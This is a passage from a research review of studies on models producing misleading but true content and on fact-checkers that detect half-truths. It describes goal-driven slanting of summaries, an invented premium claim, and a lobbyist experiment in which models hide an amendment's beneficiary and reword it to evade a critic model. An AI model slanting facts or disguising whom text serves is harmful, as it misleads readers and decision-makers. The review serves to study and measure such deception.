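ψ_frame(y) = (1 / |P_y|) × Σ φ(s, f, g)

P_y is the set of matches in which a sentence s expresses a fact f, and g is the institution's goal. For each match, φ is 1 if the wording makes the goal look more attractive than a plain statement of the fact would, −1 if it makes the goal look less attractive, and 0 if the wording is plain. The framing score is the average of φ over all matches.

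The reported result is the difference between the two summaries:

D = ψ(goal summary) − ψ(neutral summary)

Subtracting the neutral score matters because some models are cheerful about everything. Only the extra slant that appears with the goal counts.

Three more measures work similarly. Emphasis compares how much text the model gives each side. Ordering is based on which fact comes first in every pair of one favourable and one adverse fact. Specificity measures how many of the original numbers the model leaves out. The table gives the average shift on each measure, with the lowest and highest results among the 12 configurations.

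| Measure | Meaning of a positive shift | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Favourable facts survive more often than adverse ones | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis | More of the text goes to favourable facts | 0.056 | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts come earlier | 0.106 | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | More numbers disappear | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Framing | The wording favours the goal | 0.202 | 0.146 to 0.305 |

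### The facts stay in and the wording changes

With a goal, the models still included on average 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones, slightly less than the 99.31% and 99.60% they included without one. The share of summaries with all six facts fell from 96.8% to 92.9%, and the smaller Llama model included only 95.8% of adverse facts when it had a goal.

Framing shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations. The mean shift of 0.202 is equivalent to about one match in five moving from plain to favourable wording. Ordering also shifted towards the goal in all 12, and the shift was statistically significant in every configuration except GPT-5.4 Mini. With three facts on each side, there are nine pairs to compare, so the mean shift of 0.106 amounts to about one pair switching to put the favourable fact first. Emphasis was less consistent, with significant shifts in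 seven configurations. On average, the favourable facts' share of the text grew by about three percentage points.

Some individual summaries changed a lot, even though these averages seem small. The insurance plan's out-of-pocket maximum, the most the family could have to pay towards covered care in a year, is $8,900. With the enrolment goal, the model's summary still included all six facts, but it described the maximum as "just $8,900", put the lack of ordinary out-of-network cover under the heading "Emergency safety net", and ended by urging the family to enrol that day.

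The model also wrote that the limit on out-of-network care keeps premiums low, which isn't among the facts. A veracity detector could flag that sentence as unsupported, but would have no reason to flag the word "just". *JANUS* doesn't count these additions, so an unknown number of its slanted summaries also contain claims that a fact check might catch. Only the neutral instructions told the model to use nothing but the listed facts. To check whether this difference explained their results, Giannouris and colleagues deleted that instruction and reran two models. Framing barely changed, and the ordering effect shrank by about a quarter in one model and a third in the other but remained significant.

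A "neutral" summary can also lean the other way, as in the insurance example. When given no goal, the model called the same $8,900 limit "high" and the family's costs "unpredictable". D measures the distance between the two summaries, so some of a model's shift may come from dropping its usual caution rather than adding a sales pitch.

In another scenario, a company is considering compostable packaging that breaks down properly only in industrial composting plants, which many areas lack. When its goal was to win approval, Qwen3 32B moved this limitation into its "Key Advantages" section, next to a remark about the company's leadership in packaging innovation. It listed the 12% higher unit cost under "Challenges & Mitigation" and immediately suggested ways to offset it.

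The models in *JANUS* mostly kept the adverse facts but moved or reworded them, as in the buried and slanted versions of the high-street account. A detector that measured coverage would therefore have passed most of their summaries. The low omission rate may not carry over to longer sources, because the test used only six facts of about ten words each, which all fit in a short summary. A model summarising a 200-page report has to leave nearly everything out.

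Slant was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, and close to zero in law for most models. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal settings lead models to write more carefully, but they didn't test this. Their explanation is plausible because contracts and legal advice in training data tend to be precise. If it is right, slant depends on the kind of document the prompt seems to call for, and a prompt that makes an insurance summary look more like a legal disclosure might reduce it.

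Larger models and thinking modes did not reliably improve results. Thinking raised DeepSeek's average across the five measures from 0.064 to 0.114, the highest of any configuration. It also raised the average for the middle-sized Qwen model but lowered it for the largest. The two GPT models had the lowest averages.

### Whether people find the slant misleading

A favourable adjective doesn't always mislead readers, so Giannouris and colleagues checked their distortion scores against human judgement. They took the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest. Two annotators, who didn't know which instructions had produced which summary, read all 50 pairs along with the six facts and chose which summary, if either, gave a better impression than the evidence justified.

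People picked the summary written with a goal in 56% of judgements on high-scoring pairs and 14% on low-scoring pairs, so the scores track something that people recognise as misleading. But even in the high-scoring pairs, which were the most slanted, people picked the neutral summary or neither in 44% of judgements.

The annotators also chose which summary in each pair would be more likely to make someone do what the institution wanted. They picked the goal version 80% of the time in the high-scoring pairs and 50% in the low-scoring ones. The gap between 80% and 56% suggests that some summaries were persuasive without seeming unfair.

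The annotators could easily notice slant because they had the full list of facts, whereas a family choosing insurance sees only the summary. The check shows what informed people consider misleading, but not how many uninformed readers would form a false belief or what that belief would be.

*JANUS* shows that an ordinary commercial goal is enough to change how a model presents risks, even when nobody asks it to play them down. This matters to someone who reads the model's summary as neutral advice, which is easy to do when it is labelled "decision support". Some readers will object that the models did what they were asked, since an operator who asks an enrolment specialist for a summary that increases enrolment should expect some salesmanship. A human specialist would probably supply it too, but *JANUS* has no human comparison, so it can't show whether a model slants facts more than the person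 it replaces.

A short extra instruction reduced the effect in two small models. Giannouris and colleagues left the goal in place but told the models to keep every fact and not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The framing shift fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 in Llama 3.1 8B. An honest company could easily add this instruction, but someone who wants slanted summaries can leave it out.

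The measured size of the shifts depends on which model does the scoring. The main judge, Qwen3 8B, agreed exactly with a human check on 79 of 100 sampled framing judgements. When the researchers replaced it with a larger Llama model for two of the configurations, the framing shifts grew from 0.185 to 0.294 and from 0.234 to 0.315. Both judges found shifts in the same direction, so the finding that framing changes is much more certain than the figure of 0.202. The scenarios are invented, and all the tested models are older than today's strongest. Because model size made no consistent difference in the test, there is little basis for predicting whether newer models would do better.

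### Laws that hide who benefits

*JANUS* gives models a goal without telling them to hide anything, whereas Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues explicitly told models to do so in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024). The figures below come from that version of the work, which was followed by a later one, *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2025).

One model plays a lobbyist who drafts an amendment to a real US Congress bill. The amendment has a stated purpose but must also secretly benefit a particular company. A second model, the critic, receives the amendment and descriptions of four to 12 companies whose business relates to the bill, then ranks the companies by how much they stand to gain. If the critic ranks the intended company first, the lobbyist reads the critic's explanation, plans a subtler wording and tries again, up to twice.

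Dogra and colleagues give the example of a fictional company, Happyheart, which works on stem-cell treatments for heart disease. An amendment that directs research money to cardiovascular disease reveals that it is meant to benefit Happyheart. The lobbyist then changes the wording to "regenerative medicines", a category that also covers stem-cell treatments for the heart. Happyheart can still get the money, but readers can no longer tell from the text that the amendment is meant for it.

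Across about 4,400 pairs of bills and companies, critic models identified the right company in 43% to 83% of first drafts, depending on the model, compared with about 21% for random guessing. After the lobbyist models used the critics' feedback, the identification rate fell by 13.8 to 42.4 percentage points. Larger models were generally better critics, but larger lobbyist models also gained more from feedback.

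An amendment is a proposal, so it contains no claims for a veracity detector to mark true or false. It can mislead only through what legislators infer about why the wording is there and whom it serves. The critic's task was much easier than a legislator's would be, because the critic was told that one company on a short list was the hidden beneficiary.

The experiment measures what models can do when instructed, and gives little evidence of what they do by default. A drop in identification can also overstate the deception, because broader wording may help several companies, and a critic who names another one then isn't wholly mistaken. The lobbyist's instructions allowed wording that helped other companies, as long as its own company still benefited.

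### Summaries that change the tone without a goal

A model can also slant a text when nobody wants it to. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary summarising tasks and found that the summary differed in sentiment from the original in 26.42% of cases.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, explains the method. It used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score was the share of summaries whose label differed from the original's. That version tested fewer models and found a lower average score, 21.86%.

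Most changes were mild. In the earlier version, the most common change in the Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. Summaries that turned a negative review into a positive one made up only 1.4% to 2.2% of the total, depending on the model. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

A changed sentiment label also doesn't prove that a summary is misleading. A model may reduce three gushing paragraphs about a headset to two flat lines that list its features correctly. The label would change from positive to neutral, but a shopper might still get a fair idea of the product.

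Some summaries also favoured the earlier parts of the source text (10.12% in the published version). The earlier version measured this by splitting each source into thirds and counting the summaries that were noticeably closer in meaning to the first third than to the middle one. Favouring the opening can create a half-truth without any intent to mislead. If a reviewer praises a radio at length and mentions at the end that it stopped working after a week, a summary based mainly on the opening would leave out the most important fact.

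Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce these problems and found that some targeted ones worked. None worked for every model and task, and some made a model less reliable in other ways.

### Effects on readers

The same researchers tested whether altered summaries affect decisions. According to the UC San Diego news article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and headlamps or machine-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

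The university and the paper both describe this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review whose summary was positive. Such changes made up about 2% or less of Amazon summaries in the earlier version. The result shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would buy, but it doesn't show that the average summary makes people more willing to buy. The typical change made a positive review neutral, so the average summary could even make people less willing to buy.

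Research on human negotiators better shows what happens when someone deliberately misleads with true statements, which is called paltering. *Artful Paltering*, by Todd Rogers and colleagues, reports two pilot studies and six experiments in which paltering was common and many negotiators preferred it to lying outright. Negotiators who paltered tended to get more out of a deal than those who told the truth, but they were also more likely to reach no deal and to damage their reputations.

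Palterers focused on the truth of their statements, while the people they had misled focused on the false impression. People also judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when it was unprompted. If readers judge chatbots the same way, a slanted answer to "Does this plan cover my doctor?" could damage trust in a company more than a slanted brochure would. However, the experiments involved only people. A negotiator who feels misled can walk away or complain, but someone who reads a slanted summary may never discover what was wrong with it.

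Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lying with Truths* that true pieces of evidence alone often led language models to false conclusions.

### A misinformation corpus with nothing false in it

One result suggests that language models tend to produce misleading truths even when asked for lies. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had four models generate misleading stories about elections, public services, health, finance and education. Two annotators checked 150 of the stories that had passed an automatic filter. They classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false.

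It would be easy to conclude that models asked for misinformation produce misleading true content instead. The way the corpus was made suggests otherwise.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored each story on how believable it would seem to an average reader and whether people would share it. This filter kept 8,201 of 10,794 stories. It favoured plausible stories but didn't select for falsehood, and true stories are often the most plausible.

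The most direct prompts requested a confident false narrative. But Kanaan and colleagues also compared three levels of manipulation, and the mildest asked only for cautious, slightly slanted and mostly informative content. A model that followed those instructions perfectly would write something largely true. The overall acceptance rate of 76% matches the average of the rates for the three levels, so the corpus probably mixes them.

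Many of the stories also weren't misleading. About half contained several warnings about scams, such as a report of fake bank websites that steal passwords. Such warnings don't deceive anyone and may even help the reader. The annotators called eight stories misleading, but these don't fit the definition of misleading true content either, because the problem in each was a made-up statistic from the prompt.

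The annotators agreed completely on which stories were problematic, but often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable. The finding that no story in the sample was verifiably false is therefore more reliable than the count of 114 true stories.

True and unverifiable content may be hard to tell apart because of how the stories were written. In a separate exercise with two other models, Kanaan and colleagues compared neutral paragraphs with paragraphs written in response to requests for misinformation. The misinformation paragraphs contained about one to one and a half vague phrases each, such as "many residents", "some experts" or "in recent months", while the neutral ones contained none. A veracity detector would probably not flag a claim that some experts are worried, because there is almost always an expert who is.

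For another experiment in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote notices that addressed the reader and demanded an action, such as paying a fee or going to a different location. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the 196 notices they had kept and agreed that 48 asserted something false. Changing the instructions was enough to shift the output from mostly true reports to notices that were almost all false.

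### Whether misleading truth is the easiest to produce

The idea that generative models produce misleading true content "most easily" could mean that they refuse such requests less often, that they produce it more skillfully, or that they produce it without being asked. The evidence differs for each interpretation.

The most direct test would be to ask models for two accounts of each of a set of events, one false and one slanted but using only true facts, and compare how often they refuse each kind of request. None of the experiments above does this. *JANUS* covers only the slanted accounts, with no matching requests for false statements. Its models included nearly all of the six facts, which a refusal would have left out, so they can hardly ever have refused to write for an institution with a goal. The notices in *Beyond Belief* show that some models will write falsehoods on request, but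 that study doesn't compare those requests with requests for slanted truth. It therefore remains unknown whether the refusal rates differ, and by how much.

There is good reason to expect language models to refuse requests for false stories more often than requests for slanted summaries of true facts. A request for a summary that encourages people to enrol looks like ordinary office work, and usually is, whereas the problem with a request for a false story about a polling station is obvious from its wording. A developer can train a model to refuse requests like the one about the polling station with little effect on honest users, but a model that refused to write persuasive summaries would be useless to charities, shops and press offices. However, someone who wants a falsehood can also disguise the request, for instance by calling it fiction, so a comparison would have to include disguised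 requests of both kinds.

The oldest evidence on quality points against the hypothesis. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, on six tasks from disinformation campaigns. One task was to rewrite news articles from a new viewpoint, changing the tone and conclusion to suit a chosen theme. The propaganda site DCWeekly later used this technique. GPT-3 did this "reasonably well" with little human help, though the test was small. CSET judged that it excelled at producing many short messages on a theme such as climate change denial, so it was better at repeating a false message than at reworking a true article. Models have since improved so much that this ranking is mainly of historical interest.

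The third meaning has the most support. In *JANUS*, a commercial goal was enough to produce slanted wording in every configuration, and the models in Alessa and colleagues' study changed the tone of texts even without a goal. But models also produce falsehoods without being asked. Alessa and colleagues found that models gave unreliable answers to 60.33% of questions about news from after their training data ended. The enrolment summary that said "just $8,900" also included an invented claim about premiums, so the same harmless-looking request produced both slanted wording and a falsehood.

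## Tests of fact-checking systems on half-truths

Ordinary fact-checking systems catch some half-truths, although in theory they should miss them because they compare only what a text states with the evidence. On the main benchmark for this problem, six such systems found between 7% and 64% of the half-truths. Systems that also look for omissions found up to 79%, but about half of their half-true labels were wrong.

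### PolitiFact-Hidden

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) built this benchmark, PolitiFact-Hidden, for their paper *The Missing Parts*, using the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact publishes an article about each claim it checks and gives it one of six ratings. The archive is useful for studying omissions because a claim must be complete as well as accurate to earn the top rating. Tang and colleagues collected 14,994 claims, merged the six ratings into three labels, and set aside 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025 for the final test.

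| Label in the benchmark | PolitiFact ratings | Claims in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 93 |
| Half-true | Mostly True, Half True | 406 |
| False | Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | 1,501 |

Each PolitiFact article presents evidence and then a ruling that explains the rating. Tang and colleagues kept the evidence but removed the ruling so that systems couldn't read the answer. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each evidence sentence "presented" if the claim already conveys it, or "hidden" if it is relevant but missing from the claim. When people checked 50 sentences, they agreed with the model 88% of the time.

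Tang and colleagues define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits critical facts. A hidden fact is critical if revealing it would significantly change how plausible the implied claim is. In their main example, a politician boasts that unemployment is at its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the rate, 3.5%, but two hidden facts undercut the boast: most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the statistics left out many discouraged workers. A third hidden fact, that hospitality and retail had grown strongly, doesn't undercut it.

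This example is a little too easy, because the politician states the conclusion outright and a detector could extract it as a separate claim. The test set contains a better one: "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had gone up, so the fact-checking system HiSS labelled the claim true. But the claim implies that Obama's policies were to blame, although electricity rates had risen faster under George W. Bush.

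### How TRACER looks for omissions

Tang and colleagues designed TRACER to catch cases like the utility bills. After another system checks a claim and explains its verdict, TRACER reconsiders that verdict in four steps.

1. It separates stated from hidden evidence. A small language model compares each sentence of evidence with the claim and passes on only the hidden ones.
2. It infers the implied claim. A version of GPT-4o mini, which Tang and colleagues trained for this task, writes down what the speaker seems to want people to conclude. For the utility bills, this is that Obama's economic policies pushed prices up.
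3. It tests which hidden facts would undermine the implied claim. A language model lists assumptions that the implied claim depends on. One might be that bills rose faster under Obama than under earlier presidents. The model then supposes that each assumption is false and judges whether the implied claim becomes less likely. If it does, TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the assumption.
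4. It reassesses the verdict. If TRACER has found no critical hidden facts, the original label stands. If it has, a language model can change the label to half-true or false.

In the notation of causal inference, step 3 is to judge whether P(Z | do(A = false)) differs from P(Z), where Z is the implied claim, A is an assumption, and "do" means changing A while leaving everything else alone. TRACER has the language model choose between "does not change", "increases" and "decreases" without calculating either probability, so the notation is no reason to trust the answer more.

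Step 3 matters because every claim leaves something out. Tang and colleagues showed this by adding the parts of TRACER to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the implied claim raised F1 on half-truths from 0.444 to 0.509. Listing assumptions without testing them raised it to 0.612, but the average F1 across the three labels fell from 0.647 to 0.617 because the system flagged too many other claims as half-truths. Testing the assumptions raised the average to 0.657 and lowered F1 on half-truths only slightly, to 0.605.

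### Half-truths found and claims wrongly flagged

The table shows how two systems performed on the test set with and without TRACER. One, HiSS, has a language model split a claim into smaller claims and check them one by one. The other is just a prompt instructing GPT-4o mini to reason step by step before giving a verdict.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Half-truths found, of 406 | Other claims it labelled half-true |
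|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 0.444 | about 154 | about 133 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 0.605 | about 271 | about 219 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0% | 63.8% | 0.528 | about 259 | about 317 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 0.602 | about 322 | about 342 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. HiSS found 37.9% of the 406 half-truths, or about 154. It labelled about 287 claims half-true, of which 53.7% were half-truths and about 133 were not. With TRACER, it found 117 more half-truths and raised 86 more false alarms. Precision rose slightly because about 58% of the additional claims flagged were half-truths.

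The test set has only 93 true claims, so at least 126 of these 219 false alarms must have been false claims that got too lenient a verdict, which doesn't harm honest speakers. Tang and colleagues say the gains didn't come at the expense of the other labels, since F1 on true claims also rose, from 0.447 to 0.466. But that F1 can rise even if TRACER wrongly flags more true claims than HiSS alone does, as long as it labels fewer half-truths as true.

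The step-by-step prompt identified nearly two-thirds of the half-truths, a surprisingly high share for a method not specifically designed to detect omissions. But the test gave it two advantages. It could answer "half-true", a label that many detectors don't have, and the evidence it was given included the omitted facts. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that ordinary veracity detectors can't detect half-truths.

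TRACER's benefit also depends on the underlying model. Tang and colleagues ran HiSS on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where TRACER raised half-true F1 by 16 points. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, ran HiSS on GPT-4o mini, where it scored 0.512 alone and 0.615 with TRACER, a gain of about 10 points. The final scores with TRACER are nearly the same on both models, so the gain on GPT-4o mini is smaller mostly because HiSS alone scored higher there.

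### Which claims count as half-truths

PolitiFact-Hidden's label "half-true" is broader than the definition of a half-truth. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, defined PolitiFact's "mostly true" rating for their models as a claim that is accurate but needs clarification or additional information. PolitiFact-Hidden counts such a claim as half-true, even if the missing detail is minor and its absence would mislead nobody.

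By the same definitions, a "half true" claim is only partially accurate, so some claims with this rating may contain an error that a veracity detector could catch. A "mostly false" claim contains some truth but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression". This seems closer to a half-truth than many "mostly true" claims are, but PolitiFact-Hidden classifies "mostly false" claims as false. Tang and colleagues justify this by saying that the rating reflects conflicting evidence.

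TRACER's recall of 66.8% covers "mostly true" and "half true" claims together, so it doesn't show that TRACER catches two-thirds of seriously misleading true statements. TRACER might do better on those statements, since a large omission should be easier to spot than a small one, or worse, if many of the claims it caught contained an error. Separate scores for the two categories would help show which is the case.

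### When the evidence contains the answer

A bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from PolitiFact journalists, who had already found and written down what each claim left out. Wardle thought that finding the missing context was the hard part. PolitiFact-Hidden lets a system skip that search, so the results above show only how well it can recognise an important omission when given the missing facts.

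DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims, asking them to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information". When given only the claim and who made it, the standard models had an average F1 across the ratings of 0.14 to 0.32. Models that reason before answering did little better, reaching 0.38 at most. The researchers then added the six summaries of PolitiFact articles that a search of their database ranked as most similar to the claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.90, and the mean improvement across all models and settings was 233%.

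DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by a lack of access to the right information rather than by poor reasoning. Their experiment can't show this, because each of the six summaries given to a model ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six in 98% of cases, so a model could do very well by finding it and copying the verdict.

GPT-4o mini's results suggest that access to the verdict helped it a lot. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, where it could read the verdict, it scored 0.89 on six ratings. On PolitiFact-Hidden, where it had the journalists' evidence but not the verdict, it scored 0.643 with the step-by-step prompt, though choosing among three labels should be easier than choosing among six. The two tests used different claims and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

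Web search similarly raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76, but 46% of the answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Google's Gemini models, which almost never cited a page, did slightly worse with search than without it. Looking up an existing fact-check is a good way to handle old claims that politicians repeat, but it can't help with a half-truth that nobody has checked yet.

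DeVerna and colleagues' paper breaks down only the best and worst results by rating; the rest are in a public repository. On "half true" claims, GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries had an F1 of 0.97, while Meta's smallest Llama model, with neither, had an F1 of 0. Neither score is a good guide to how a working detector would perform, because GPT-4o could read the answer and the Llama model was tiny and had no evidence to work from.

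### Searching for the missing context

*Debating the Unspoken* tests a system, RADAR, with less help. RADAR receives the 20 passages that a search engine ranks as most relevant to the claim, from a pool of 41,952 documents. Some are irrelevant, and the crucial one may be missing. But the pool is the benchmark's own evidence corpus, so it should contain the context that PolitiFact's journalists considered important. Finding missing context on the open web would be harder when nobody has yet pointed out the omission.

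RADAR stages a debate between copies of one language model. A "politician" builds the most persuasive case for the claim that the passages allow, and a "scientist" looks for missing context and weak support. They exchange openings, rebuttals and closing statements before a "judge" picks a label. To save time, the judge can stop the debate early if

s = p(stop) − p(continue) ≥ τₛ and c ≥ τᵥ

Here s measures how strongly the judge's output favours stopping, c is its confidence in its top-ranked label, and the thresholds τₛ and τᵥ were tuned on separate claims. The second condition is meant to stop the judge from ending a debate while its confidence is still split between labels.

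The politician and scientist roles helped with a claim about the Ukrainian boxer Wladimir Klitschko. He did auction his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for Ukrainian children, but he did so in 2012, ten years before the full-scale Russian invasion that readers would connect it with. A single model labelled the claim true. A debate between an ordinary advocate and a critic ended with the same label, even though the critic pointed out the date. The politician and scientist made much the same points, but their judge labelled the claim half-true because the implied timing was misleading.

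Using GPT-4o mini and retrieved passages, RADAR scored an F1 of 0.565 on half-truths, compared with 0.415 for the same system without a debate. Two rival systems scored lower still. FIRE, which alternates between searching and checking, scored 0.341, and D2D, a debate with fixed sides, scored 0.397. RADAR scored 0.611 when it had all of PolitiFact's evidence for each claim, so having to search lowered its F1 by about 0.05. TRACER on top of HiSS scored 0.615 with the same full evidence, so RADAR's debate is no better than that combination at finding half-truths once the evidence is complete. Tang and colleagues didn't test TRACER with retrieved passages.

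Retrieval matters more when the system sees fewer passages. In a sample of 150 claims, half-true F1 was 0.418 with one passage, 0.548 with five and 0.615 with 20. The order and layout of the passages may matter too. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy depends on both whether the evidence is present and how the prompt organises it.

A debate may not be the best use of the extra computation. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared a different multi-role procedure, in which models propose findings and another model audits them, with asking one model five times and taking the majority answer. The single model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly. The majority vote got 196 right, and using the multi-role procedure to correct the single model got 195 right with a similar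 amount of computation. RADAR beat D2D while generating less text, so its roles probably help, but Tang and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote.

### The cost to true claims

*Debating the Unspoken* shows how each system labeled the claims it got wrong, which the results for TRACER don't. The table gives the labels that three systems assigned to the 93 true claims and the 406 half-truths. All three used retrieved passages and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

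| System | True claims labelled true / half-true / false | Half-truths labelled true / half-true / false |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 73 / 9 / 11 | 155 / 126 / 125 |
| D2D | 33 / 39 / 21 | 71 / 175 / 160 |
| RADAR | 53 / 31 / 9 | 45 / 260 / 101 |

RADAR caught more omissions than FIRE, passing only 45 half-truths as true compared with FIRE's 155. But it also wrongly labelled 40 of the 93 true claims half-true or false, twice as many as FIRE did. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scientist's criticism can raise minor points that lead RADAR to label a true claim half-true.

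This tradeoff looks good on PolitiFact-Hidden because the test set has more than four half-truths for every true claim. Most places where someone might use a detector have a much higher proportion of true claims. If a platform ran RADAR on 900 true posts and 100 half-truths with the same error rates, it would correctly label 64 of the half-truths but wrongly label 300 of the true posts half-true. Fewer than one in five of its half-true labels would be right. The real share might be higher, since PolitiFact tends to check claims that already sound doubtful, and ordinary true posts may be easier to label correctly. It would have to be much higher before a platform could show readers the labels without a person checking them first.

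On the sample of 150 claims, 50 with each label, adding debaters lowered F1 on true claims and left F1 on half-true claims at about 0.60. With one, two and three agents, F1 on true claims was 0.539, 0.468 and 0.300. F1 on false claims rose from 0.707 to 0.815 when the second agent joined. This suggests that much of the debate's advantage on the full test set comes from calling fewer false claims half-true, rather than from noticing more omissions. The sample is small, so this explanation is tentative.

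The table also shows that a system can miss a half-truth by calling it false. RADAR failed to label 146 half-truths correctly, and it called 101 of them false. Readers would at least get a warning about these claims, although it would wrongly describe them as false rather than half-true.

RADAR's instructions direct the judge to consider the evidence, but also the question "Does this align with common sense and universal human values?" and the practical impact on families and communities. The last two considerations don't help determine whether a claim omits something, and they could unfairly make the judge harsher on accurate but unwelcome claims, though Tang and colleagues didn't test for this.

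### Cherry-picking in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, provides another test. Besides "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", it has the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". In one example, a US congressman said in 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

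*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the second of two competitions held by the dataset's creators. A system got credit for a claim only if it chose the right verdict and its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. Of the 1,000 test claims, 17 involved cherry-picking. Two of the seven teams scored 0.06 on these, equivalent to getting one right, and the other five scored zero.

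These scores are very low, but the test was hard for every kind of claim. The winning system scored 33.17% overall. It had to run on a single graphics card, use open models and check each claim within a minute on average. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the first competition scored 63%. That competition allowed large commercial models and used a different measure of evidence quality, so the drop doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse.

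The teams also had little reason to predict the cherry-picking class. About 72% of the test claims were false, so leaning towards "refuted" improved a system's score overall, and some teams never predicted the rarer verdicts. Human evaluators checked a sample of the systems' evidence and judged some of it to be conflicting or cherry-picked. In those cases, the systems had labelled the claim refuted 65% of the time and supported 24% of the time. As with RADAR, the more common mistake was to call such a claim false.

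RADAR did better on AVeriTeC than the other systems that Tang and colleagues ran, but its F1 on the cherry-picking class was only 0.238, less than half its score on PolitiFact-Hidden with the same roles and instructions. The class is much rarer in AVeriTeC, which lowers precision, and the claims and evidence are different, so it's hard to say how much of the drop reflects a weaker ability to spot omissions.

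In *The Missing Parts*, Tang and colleagues object that this class covers conflicting evidence rather than omission. A claim gets the label when some evidence supports it and some contradicts it, but a half-truth can be accurate with no evidence against it. For example, nothing in the record contradicts the statement that the utility bills went up. The distinction is fair, but the two categories overlap. In the greenhouse example, the congressman's claim omits the 2018 rise, which also conflicts with it. *Debating the Unspoken*, which shares two authors with *The Missing Parts*, even describes the class as covering accurate claims that mislead by omitting context.

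AVeriTeC may also leave out many of the hardest cases. For the 2025 test set, two annotators had to reach the same verdict independently. If they disagreed, a second pair tried, and the organisers discarded the claim if that pair also disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but people are more likely to disagree about whether an omission matters than about whether a number is wrong. With only 17 cherry-picking claims left, one lucky guess raises a team's score on that class by about six percentage points.

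### Omissions as a clue to fake news

Another approach is to compare a news item with what other outlets reported at the time. OmiGraph, the system Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, collects related articles from the preceding days and splits them and the item into short segments. A language model compares the segments and describes what the item left out and why its author might have omitted it. OmiGraph links the segments in a network and classifies the item as real or fake using the pattern of omissions and an ordinary detector's output.

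Wang and colleagues tested OmiGraph on English posts from Twitter and fact-checking sites and on Chinese posts from Weibo, with more than 1.5 million news articles for comparison. It improved every detector they combined it with, by an average of 5.4 points of F1. BERT, a standard text classifier, improved from 0.711 to 0.753 in English and from 0.785 to 0.841 in Chinese. The largest gain, 17 points, was for a plain language model that had done poorly on the English posts by itself.

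These results show that omissions help to identify fake news, but not that they help to identify half-truths. Posts are labelled only as real or fake, so accurate but misleading posts have no label of their own, and the average improvement could come entirely from posts with false claims. In Wang and colleagues' main example, a post says that Chicago has an official policy of protecting "criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph detected that the post left out the city's dispute with the Trump administration over its immigration policy. The omission is real, but the main problem is how the post describes the policy.

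Real news items also omit information. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort omissions from 500 items in each language into eight types. Fake items more often left out comparative data and other people's viewpoints, while real items more often simplified complex issues. This difference may help a detector distinguish dishonest omissions from ordinary editing, though a language model produced both the categories and the sorting.

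OmiGraph also worked fairly well without any real news for comparison. When a language model made up the missing context, the BERT version scored up to 0.742 in English, keeping about three-quarters of the improvement. This is useful where no archive exists, but it also means that part of the gain may come from what the language model had already learned about suspicious stories rather than from facts the item omitted.

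### AI-written half-truths and newer models

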